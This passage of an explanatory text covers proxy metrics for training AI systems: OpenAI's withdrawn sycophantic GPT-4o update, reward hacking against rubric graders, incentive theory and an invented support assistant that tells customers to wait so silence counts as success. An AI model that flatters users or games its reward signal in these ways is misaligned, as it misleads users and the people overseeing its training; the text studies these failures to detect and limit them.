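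The clearest gains were in the content people saw. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In 2022 it added a model that predicted dislike, using signals such as clicks on the "x" that removes a post. "Worth your time" survey results rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

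The main drawback was lower activity in the short run. Quality terms in Facebook's and YouTube's rankings reduced activity at first but later raised it, as the previous section showed. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other models did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

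Large ranking changes have typically shifted broad measures such as satisfaction and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, a major change to Facebook's ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 per cent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Effects this small make well-being a poor target for an ordinary two-week test. Ranking may still affect well-being in ways these experiments miss, such as by changing what publishers choose to produce.

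User controls have a different weakness, which is that people's choices partly reflect the default setting. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure alone shows how many people prefer hidden counts.

Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive" elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider these surveys and better quality scores the most promising next steps, though much of their evidence comes from leaked documents and private experience.

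### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the training data and how memory was handled. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably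 amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.1 and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The candid reply still scores 0.2 higher on the main signal, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

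Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers. If users tend to reward agreement, these measures can favour a sycophantic model, just as a training reward based on user ratings can.

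A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account adds that OpenAI will evaluate sycophancy before each release and may block a launch over testers' concerns even when an A/B test looks good. Both come from OpenAI itself, and neither gives results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

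### Scoring a reply against a rubric

Customers can say whether they liked a reply, but they may not know whether it was correct or complete. Experts can judge this better, and a rubric lets a firm reuse their judgement. Someone lists the criteria for a good reply and gives each a weight. A grader then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. In the version that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use, the score is

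R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

Ms Okafor, the invented customer from earlier, is still owed £30. Suppose the firm's staff write five criteria for a reply to her complaint.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct refund of £30 | 4 | Met | Not met (promises £50) |
| Says when the money will arrive | 2 | Not met | Met |
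| Explains what went wrong | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Apologises | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Met | Met |
| Score | 10 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Reply B scores higher even though it promises the wrong amount, because the weighted sum lets several minor virtues outweigh a serious error.

One remedy is to add criteria for things a reply should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives such criteria negative weights, and a reply that avoids the fault gains the size of the weight. If staff add "promises money the customer is not owed" with a weight of −4, Reply A scores (5 + 4)/14, or 0.64, and Reply B scores 6/14, or 0.43. The order is now right, but an empty reply would score 4/14, or 0.29, because it promises nothing. Another remedy is to give no points to a reply that fails an essential criterion.

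### What the evidence says about writing criteria

Writing good criteria takes a lot of expert time. Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of how models handle medical conversations. If each took five minutes (an invented figure), that would be about 4,000 hours of work. In their survey of research on rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call human expertise the gold standard but too costly for routine use. Many teams therefore ask language models to write the rubrics.

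Model-written rubrics can make judging less accurate. In one test that the survey cites, model-written rubrics without quality control reduced GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. In another, covering 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27 per cent. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasise format and length, and to omit unstated requirements such as whether a task was possible or safe.

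Expert rubrics can also miss what experts value. In a test on legal work, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Choosing the better of two pieces of work at a time gave a correlation of 0.908. A good legal argument may depend on how its parts fit together, which separate criteria can miss.

Chen and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about rubrics, but one of their arguments needs care. They cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true goal that has no correlation with the rubric's score. They use it first to argue that rubrics are better than a single overall score, and later that fixed rubrics have a fundamental limit. Because the proof is about criteria, it supports the second point much better than the first. It also shows only that such a goal exists,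 and a firm's actual goal may be one its rubric tracks well.

The evidence for yes-or-no criteria is more direct. In studies the survey describes, people agreed with one another more often when they had a checklist, or when researchers had broken a rating scale into yes-or-no questions. A firm can also use a rubric to see which criterion a reply failed, which it can't learn from an overall mark of 6 out of 10.

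### Letting a program check what it can

A program can check some rubric criteria without relying on an opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train models that answer questions about images. Several leading models draft a rubric for each question, and the system checks each criterion in one of two ways. If the criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. If it concerns meaning or style, a language model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

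For Reply B, the language model would extract "£50" and the program would compare this with £30 and return a fail. A judge would decide whether the explanation of what went wrong was adequate.

The system hides the target from the language model used as the extractor, because the model might otherwise copy it. It also hides the image on both routes, because a grader that can work out the answer from the image may give credit to a reply that never stated it.

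The system divides criteria into essential and additional ones. A reply scores zero if it fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, so Reply B would score zero. The system also spreads out scores that are close together, to give the learning algorithm a clearer difference between them. For example, if several attempts pass a criterion with scores between 0.91 and 0.99, it can stretch that range to 0.5 to 1.

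Yu and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on three sets of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score before training was 73.5.

| Training questions | Reward for the final answer only | Rubric reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

The reported gain is 4.7 points, from 73.5 to 78.2, but checking only the final answer produced 3.9 of those points on the same questions. All the scores are also likely to be somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the saved version of each model that did best on those same benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have definite answers, so the results show that rubrics can improve training on partly checkable tasks, but not that they can teach a model to do something like write a good letter.

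The audit of the grader is more useful to the support firm. The researchers built 1,000 faulty answers and measured the false-pass rate for each kind of fault. They repeated the audit with parts of the design removed.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False passes: no final answer | False passes: plausible but wrong | False passes: built to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0 per cent | 11.5 per cent | 5.6 per cent | 18.0 per cent |
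| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Target values visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The program check made the grader very slightly less accurate on ordinary answers, so a team that tested only on those might have dropped it. The check helped on faulty answers, which matter more in training because a model can learn to produce whatever the grader accepts. Even the full design accepted 18 per cent of the answers built to fool it.

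### How far model graders agree with experts

The 95 per cent in that audit is agreement with the combined verdicts of several leading models, and no human expert took part. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with human graders before using them as a reference panel for medical and scientific answers. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. These scores are within the range that other studies have found between human graders. So these models still disagree with experts fairly often, about as often as experts disagree with one another.

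Cheaper graders did worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 per cent of criteria in both fields, and GPT-4o mini on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science. In science, GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit on 19.8 per cent of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4 per cent. The paper reports these as false-positive and false-negative rates, but they add up to 100 with the agreement figure, so they are shares of all verdicts. The false-pass rate, which is measured only over criteria that the answer failed, must be higher, and would be about 40 per cent if answers failed half the criteria.

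Teams still use weak graders because they are cheaper. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.60 per million of output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. Suppose grading one support reply takes 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. A million gradings, which a training run can easily need, would cost $420 with GPT-4o mini and $9,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

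Model graders also have consistent biases. Studies in Chen and colleagues' survey found that verdicts changed with the order of the criteria and with small changes in their wording. Graders favoured answers from their own family of models, in some cases accepting as many as half of the wrong ones. Switching graders leaves the bias from the prompt's layout in place, and rewriting the prompt doesn't stop a grader from favouring its own style.

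### Whether a rubric only moves the proxy

Supporters argue that rubrics extend verification to open-ended work. A program can't check whether medical advice is good, but a grader can check whether it mentions the right warning signs, and a learning algorithm can use the result. Critics reply that the result is still a proxy for quality, and that it depends on which criteria somebody wrote and how a grader reads them.

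*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the grader's part of the problem as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Averaging over many replies tends to remove a grader's random errors but not its biases. A model can therefore raise its score by appealing to those biases, for example by writing longer answers, while the quality of its answers stays the same or falls.

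Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upward. Better grading therefore removed much of the problem, though at a higher price.

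Writing criteria differently can easily reduce some of the remaining errors. In about a third of 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The support firm's rubric avoids this by splitting "says how much the refund is and when it will arrive" into two criteria. In other cases, the grader credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer on roughly the right topic.

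A better grader cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges asked for an overall opinion without the rubric preferred the original model, while judges using the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics that mostly reward including things encourage a model to add more, although the link between such criteria and the decline is a correlation. The judges without a rubric were also language models and had their own biases. The result still supports the critics, because improving the grader did not fix the problem.

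Yang and colleagues tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of its criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized". On science questions, a stronger judge's score for their largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end of training when about half the criteria were left out each time, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training, which could complement random omission.

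The critics are right that a rubric is still a proxy, but splitting it into separate criteria makes it easier to check and correct. The support firm can have a program check the refund amount, audit the grader's verdicts on explanations, and rewrite a criterion that produces too many false passes. It can't do any of this with a single score for "helpfulness". The firm also needs some judgements made without the rubric. Staff could compare pairs of replies from the old and new versions of the assistant, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. If they preferred the old version but the new one scored higher on the rubric, their reasons would suggest what the rubric had left out.

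## Choosing between a ready proxy and a richer objective

The support firm already logs whether each conversation passes its seven-day rule, meaning no hand-off to staff and no new message within seven days. It could also ask customers whether their problems were solved, which is closer to the goal. The choice depends on how much worse a guide the logged rate is than the survey, and on how long the firm can wait for enough survey answers.

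### How long each measure takes

Suppose the firm wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given change in a success rate, at the usual two-sided 5 per cent level. It needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

results on each version of the assistant, where p is the current rate and d is the change. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent chance. All the firm's figures are invented, including the assumption that 5 per cent of customers answer the survey.

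| Measure | Current rate | Change to detect | Results per version | Conversations per version | Time to test both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rate | 75 per cent | 2 points | 7,350 | 7,350 | Six weeks |
| Logged rate | 75 per cent | 1 point | 29,400 | 29,400 | Six months |
| Survey | 65 per cent | 2 points | 8,900 | 178,000 | Three years |

Detecting a two-point change takes a similar number of results with either measure, but the firm has to hold twenty conversations to get one survey answer.

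The second row is the fairer comparison. The firm's audit showed that errors in the seven-day rule roughly halve the measured size of any real improvement, so a two-point rise in problems solved would raise the logged rate by about one point. Using the logged rate would still take a sixth of the time. Staff could avoid the low response rate by judging a random sample of conversations themselves, but 17,800 judgements at ten minutes each would take about 3,000 hours.

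These calculations cover only how quickly a measure responds. A larger sample will not show whether the logged rate rose because more customers gave up.

### Distortion and noise

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two parameters. Distortion is the mismatch between the actions that the measure rewards and the actions that matter. Risk comes from the luck that also affects the measure. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a version of the model with two actions, in amounts a₁ and a₂:

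result = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + luck

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + other luck.

The employer wants the result but can pay only for the measure. She pays a fixed sum plus b for each unit of the measure, and the worker's effort costs him ½a₁² + ½a₂². The worker increases each action until another unit would cost him as much as it earns him, so he chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂.

The pairs (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) can be drawn as arrows with lengths |f| and |g| and an angle θ between them. If the measure rewards the two actions in the same proportions as they matter, the arrows point the same way and cos θ is 1. If it rewards only irrelevant actions, cos θ is 0. The value of the work, after subtracting the cost of effort and a charge for risk, is

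b|f||g| cos θ − ½b²|g|² − ½b²rσ².

The last term comes from the standard economic model of incentives. Here σ² is the variance of the luck in the measure and r is the worker's aversion to risk. Writing k for rσ²/|g|², the best bonus rate is

b = (|f|/|g|) × cos θ/(1 + k),

and the value at that rate is ½|f|² cos²θ/(1 + k). A perfect measure would give ½|f|², so

share of achievable value = cos²θ/(1 + k).

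Suppose support staff can either solve problems or discourage customers from writing again. Only solving problems matters, so f = (1, 0). A bonus based on a noiseless log with g = (0.6, 0.8) rewards discouragement more than solving, and cos θ is 0.6. At the best bonus rate, which is also 0.6, the staff do 0.36 units of solving and 0.48 of discouraging. The work is worth 0.36 and the effort costs 0.18, which leaves 0.18, or 36 per cent of the possible 0.50. A bonus rate of 1 would leave only 20 per cent, and at 1.2 the cost of effort would cancel the whole benefit.

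Suppose a richer measure has a cos θ of 0.95 but is noisy. With k = 1, it yields 0.95²/2, or 45 per cent of the achievable value, so it beats the log. With k = 2, it yields 0.95²/3, or 30 per cent, and the log is better. The two measures yield the same value when k is about 1.5.

Gibbons uses the model to show that a measure can correlate closely with the result and still be a bad one to reward. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because of the business cycle, but paying a manager on earnings still encourages her to ignore long-term work. He concludes that alignment matters more than noise. But his version of the two-action model assumes a worker who doesn't mind risk, so noise does no harm. If the worker dislikes risk, a noisy measure with a cos θ of 0.95 can work less well than a less noisy one with a cos θ of 0.6.

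His examples show how much alignment varies between jobs. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. A windscreen-fitting firm that switched from salaries to piece rates raised its output, but few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor.

### What noise costs a machine

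A program has only a limited number of samples from which to learn which actions worked. This limit takes the place of the worker's risk aversion, which a program does not have. If a measure is noisy, an experiment will more often pick the worse version, and a learning algorithm will more often reinforce a reply that was merely lucky.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula for this cost. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in an experiment and the true effect on the north star. This is

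quality = ρ/√(1 + k),

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics across experiments. Here k is the variance of the sampling error in the proxy's estimated effect, divided by the variance of its true effects. Squaring the formula gives ρ²/(1 + k), which has the same form as the result from the contract model. The important difference is that k now depends on the size of the experiment. Doubling the number of users halves it, while ρ stays the same. More data therefore reduces noise but does nothing about distortion.

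The support firm can use the formula to compare its two measures. Suppose that the true effects of changes to the assistant have a standard deviation of about two points on each measure, and that ρ is 0.6 for the logged rate and 0.95 for the survey. In a one-month test, each version gets 5,000 conversations but only 250 survey answers, so k is about 0.19 for the logged rate and 4.55 for the survey. Their qualities are 0.55 and 0.40, so the logged rate is the better guide. A longer test improves both, but it improves the survey more, and the survey overtakes the logged rate after a little under three months.

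That is much sooner than the three years in the table. The power calculation gives the time needed to be fairly sure of detecting a two-point change, while the quality formula shows which measure gives the better guess. A firm that has to decide in three months can reasonably prefer the survey, even though most of its results won't be statistically significant.

The correlation ρ equals cos θ if past changes varied every kind of action independently and by similar amounts. In practice, people tested only the changes they thought worth trying. Perhaps no engineer ever wrote a version that told customers to wait ten days. The logged rate's ρ across past experiments would then overstate how well it works as a reward for reinforcement learning, which can discover that trick.

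### Weakening the incentive

If the only ready measure leaves out something important, an employer can attach a smaller reward to that measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

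In their model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. If test scores contain no noise, the best bonus for a unit of basic teaching is

B₁ − B₂d,

where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of the other teaching, and d is the amount of the other teaching that it displaces. With invented figures, suppose a unit of basic teaching is worth £10 and displaces half a unit of something worth £12. The bonus should then be £10 − £6, or £4. If the displaced teaching is worth £24 a unit, the formula gives −£2. A teacher could easily lower her pupils' scores to collect a negative bonus, so the school should offer none. This can hold even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

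Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more extreme case, that of a home-improvement contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without some of these unmeasured qualities. Effort he puts into one leaves less for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance, the best sets the rate at zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

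A language model has habits from earlier training rather than any such willingness to work. The firm can optimise the logged rate weakly, for example by stopping training early or penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. This preserves most of the model's habits, whether good or poor, so it works best when those habits are already good.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting what an agent may do, and giving easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another. The support firm could block replies that tell customers to wait before writing again. It could also train one assistant hard on password resets, where a program can check for a successful login, and give billing disputes to another assistant that it doesn't train on customer silence.

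Chaigneau (2026) extends the theory by showing that firms do best to hire managers who are biased towards the poorly measured parts of the job. The firm can then offer strong incentives for the well-measured parts, because the manager won't neglect the others. A developer might similarly train a model to be honest before rewarding it for resolved conversations. The comparison is limited because further training can change the model's preferences, whereas a bonus doesn't change the manager's.

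### Blending a proxy with the north star

A firm that has both measures doesn't have to choose one. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers experiments that record the north star but are usually too small to detect changes in it. The firm calculates

blend = a × (estimated effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (estimated effect on the north star)

and launches a change if the blend is significantly above zero. Chou chooses the weight a, between 0 and 1, that gives the largest expected improvement in the north star. For large enough experiments, the best pair of weights is approximately proportional to

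(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ is a table of the variances and covariance of the true effects on the two metrics across experiments, and Γ is its column for the north star. Ω is the corresponding table for differences between individual users, n is the number of users on each version, and z is the number of standard errors that a result must exceed for a launch. As n grows, the noise term 2Ω/n approaches zero and all the weight moves to the north star. A higher z moves weight towards the less noisy metric.

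In Chou's simulations, the true effects have a variance of 1 for the proxy and 0.01 for the north star, and a correlation of 0.8. Between users, the variances are 25 and 16 and the covariance is 8. The threshold z is 1.645. Putting these values into the formula gives the weights below. The other columns show the chance of launching a change that has no effect on the north star.

| Users per version | Weight on the proxy | False launches, proxy only | False launches, blend | False launches, north star only |
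|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93 per cent | 28 per cent | 28 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 21 per cent | 42 per cent | 27 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 100,000 | 2 per cent | 48 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |

With the proxy alone, larger experiments make false launches more common, because they are more likely to detect movement in the proxy even when a change doesn't move the north star. The blend avoids this by relying less on the proxy as the estimate of the north star becomes more precise. Its false-launch rate is still well above 5 per cent in small experiments, a trade-off for catching more of the changes that work.

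The weights also depend on each metric's units. At 10,000 users, the proxy has a weight of 21 per cent, but true effects on it are typically ten times as large as those on the north star. A typical effect on the proxy therefore contributes nearly three times as much to the blend as a typical effect on the north star. A firm should put both metrics on a common scale before treating the weights as measures of importance.

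Chou applied the method to 15 tests at Netflix, with 50 treatment arms (the versions under test). The north star was a measure he calls plays, and the proxy was an earlier step he calls clicks. About 60 per cent of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, and about 25 per cent on plays. The best blend put all the weight on clicks below about 2 million users per arm, 52 per cent at the median size of about 5 million, and about 10 per cent at 25 million.

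The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size in the data. This was almost guaranteed, because Chou chose the weights to maximise that return and calculated it with the same model. The more informative result is that clicks alone did better than plays alone, even at 25 million users per arm. Effects on the two metrics were closely related in these tests, so the low noise in clicks mattered more than the better alignment of plays. A firm whose changes often raise clicks without raising plays would get a different result.

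A good proxy also affects how a firm should divide its users among experiments. Chou shows that, at ordinary launch thresholds, the expected return per user falls as an experiment grows. A firm whose tests are already large enough to detect the effects it cares about should therefore put spare users into another test, assuming the next idea is as promising as the earlier ones.

### Combining several proxies

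Sometimes the north star arrives too late to include in a blend, as renewals do for the support firm. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead combine several proxies, choosing weights that maximise the quality of the combination. They compare this to choosing investments, with each proxy's covariance with the north star as its return and its noise as its risk. If two proxies move together, the second adds little to the combination, just as buying a second, similar share does little to spread an investor's risk.

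They tested this on 307 past experiments from a large recommendation system, using three proxies chosen by experts. They estimated the weights from three-quarters of the experiments and evaluated them on the rest, repeating this until each quarter had served as the test set. Their method adjusts the weights to the experiment's size, whereas the older method they compared it with uses the same weights for every experiment.

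| Metric | Share of tests with a significant result | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18.1 per cent | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older combination | 18.2 per cent | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 | 6.2 per cent | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Proxy 2 | 36.8 per cent | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 | 16.6 per cent | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The agreement score rises when a metric and the long-term outcome lead to the same significant conclusion, and falls when they lead to opposite ones. Proxy 1 agreed well with the long-term outcome but seldom reacted, while Proxy 2 reacted often but agreed less. In larger experiments, the new method gives more weight to noisier proxies that are better aligned with the long-term outcome.

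The new combination is better than any single proxy, but its quality is still low, at 0.302. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that an estimate has the same sign as the true long-term effect is ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. That is about 60 per cent for the new combination and 59 per cent for the older one. Many of the errors will involve changes with very small effects, where the wrong choice does little harm. But better weights can't make up for proxies that contain little information about the outcome.

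Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that new experiments resemble past ones, so the weights, like a surrogate index, suit only the kind of experiment they came from.

### Training on clicks that Meta had already logged

Meta used existing records to train a model that writes advertisements. Its advertising software suggests alternative wordings of a business's text, and the business chooses which to use. At first, the model behind this feature imitated a curated set of rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement, AdLlama, which Meta trained to raise the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

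The records came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same advertisement, with the same image, title and intended audience. Meta grouped these texts into about 7 million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as better. It then trained a reward model to predict these labels. Meta didn't need to hire raters or add logging for this step.

The reward model was right on about 57 per cent of unseen pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Part of the reason is that the labels are unreliable. Meta included texts with as few as 2,000 views. At a click-through rate of 3 per cent, the difference between two such texts has a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points, so chance decides the winner of many close pairs. Meta's software is also designed to show the best-performing text more often, so the texts in a pair may have reached different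 kinds of people even though the advertiser's settings were the same.

Meta then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, with the objective

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × (length of the text).

The second term weakens the incentive in the way described earlier, and the third counteracts a tendency to write longer and longer text. The predicted reward rose reliably, but after a point the text became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a version from before this happened, the team used a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgements. So the logged clicks were not enough to decide when to stop training.

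In a ten-week trial from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was roughly 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent (p = 0.03). The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the gain could be very small or about twice that estimate. A simpler calculation, total clicks divided by total views, gave a larger difference, 3.44 against 3.04 per cent.

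Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, although they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. The extra variations may also explain part of the gain in clicks, because they gave Meta's software more texts to choose from for each advertisement.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can use a noisy, ready-made record to improve the number being recorded. The researchers did not measure whether people bought more. They acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for conversions, such as purchases, which are so rare that their rate is much noisier. Suppose 3 per cent of views lead to a click and 2 per cent of clicks lead to a purchase (the second figure is invented). If views are independent, detecting a 6.7 per cent relative improvement would take about 110,000 views per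 version for clicks and 5.8 million for purchases.

The paper nevertheless describes the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That follows only if the extra clicks were about as likely to lead to a sale as the others, and clicks won by clickbait are less likely to. Purchases might have been too noisy for training, but Meta could still have reported them for the whole experiment, with a suitably wide uncertainty interval. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, also say that the training did not account for creativity, obedience to an advertiser's instructions or the variety of advertisements that users see.

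### When new instrumentation is worth its cost

New instrumentation is worth buying if the better decisions it leads to are worth more than it costs to build and run. The quality formula gives a way to estimate this. If a firm launches every change with a positive estimated effect, and the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, its average gain per test is

0.4 × quality × s,

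where s is the standard deviation of the true effects on the goal. To find the gain from a better measure, the firm replaces the quality in this formula with the difference between the two measures' qualities.

For the support firm, s is two points, and the logged rate has a quality of 0.55 in a one-month test. Payment records and courier scans exist for 2,500 conversations a month, but suppose the firm has not yet linked them to its chat log. If the linked records had a ρ of 0.95, and changes affected these conversations in the same way as the others, their quality would be 0.69. This increase of 0.14 would raise the share of problems solved by about 0.11 percentage points per test, or about 130 more solved problems over a year of 120,000 conversations. If each solved problem is worth £5 to the firm, the better measure would add about £650 per test.

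Linking the records for £4,000 would therefore pay for itself after seven monthly tests, provided that each improvement lasts a year and the link costs little to maintain. Telephoning 2,500 random customers would give similar information, but at £2 a call it would cost £5,000 per test, far more than the information is worth. The survey's quality was only 0.40, so replacing the logged rate with it would make monthly decisions worse even if the survey were free, though the firm could still include it in a blend.

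The calculation needs an estimate of ρ, which comes from past experiments that recorded both measures. The support firm has no such experiments, so it should start with a modest audit of conversations from both versions in its next few tests. If the logged rate and the audit results often point to different versions as better, by more than chance would explain, distortion is the problem and new records are worth considering. If they differ only within sampling error, the firm should keep the logged rate and run larger tests.

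It is worth spending more than this calculation suggests when using reinforcement learning, because ρ is based on changes that people wrote and the model may find others. Before training on the logged rate, the support firm should at least record the failures that would raise that rate, such as unpaid refunds and customers who close their accounts without writing again. Even if these records are too sparse or slow to serve as a reward, they can be frequent enough for the firm to stop a bad release.

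## Watching the target while it is optimised

Suppose the support firm now trains its assistant by reinforcement learning, rewarding every conversation that passes the seven-day rule. Over the next month, the measured success rate rises from 75 to 80 per cent. Correcting this with the error rates from the first audit gives a true rate of 75 per cent, ten points higher than before. But when staff judge a new random sample of 400 conversations, they find that the assistant still solves only 65 per cent of problems. (All the firm's figures are invented.)

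| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, and the rule passes | 240 | 240 |
| Solved, but the rule fails | 20 | 20 |
| Not solved, but the rule passes | 60 | 80 |
| Not solved, and the rule fails | 80 | 60 |
| Measured rate | 75 per cent | 80 per cent |
| True rate | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| False-pass rate | 60/140, or 43 per cent | 80/140, or 57 per cent |
| Measured rate, corrected with the first audit's error rates | 65 per cent | 75 per cent |

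The whole gain comes from customers who have stopped writing although their problems remain unsolved. A small change in the assistant's advice could produce it. Before training, 43 per cent of customers with unsolved problems stopped writing. If the assistant tells a quarter of them to wait ten days before writing again, and they all do, the share rises to 0.75 × 43 + 25, or 57 per cent.

The rule and the log work as they did before. An audit measures the error rates for the replies in its sample, but training then changes the replies by favouring those that pass. Silence is then no longer a reliable sign that a problem was solved, much as day-7 visits were no longer a reliable sign of habit once notifications were sent every seven days.

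### Errors that training can exploit

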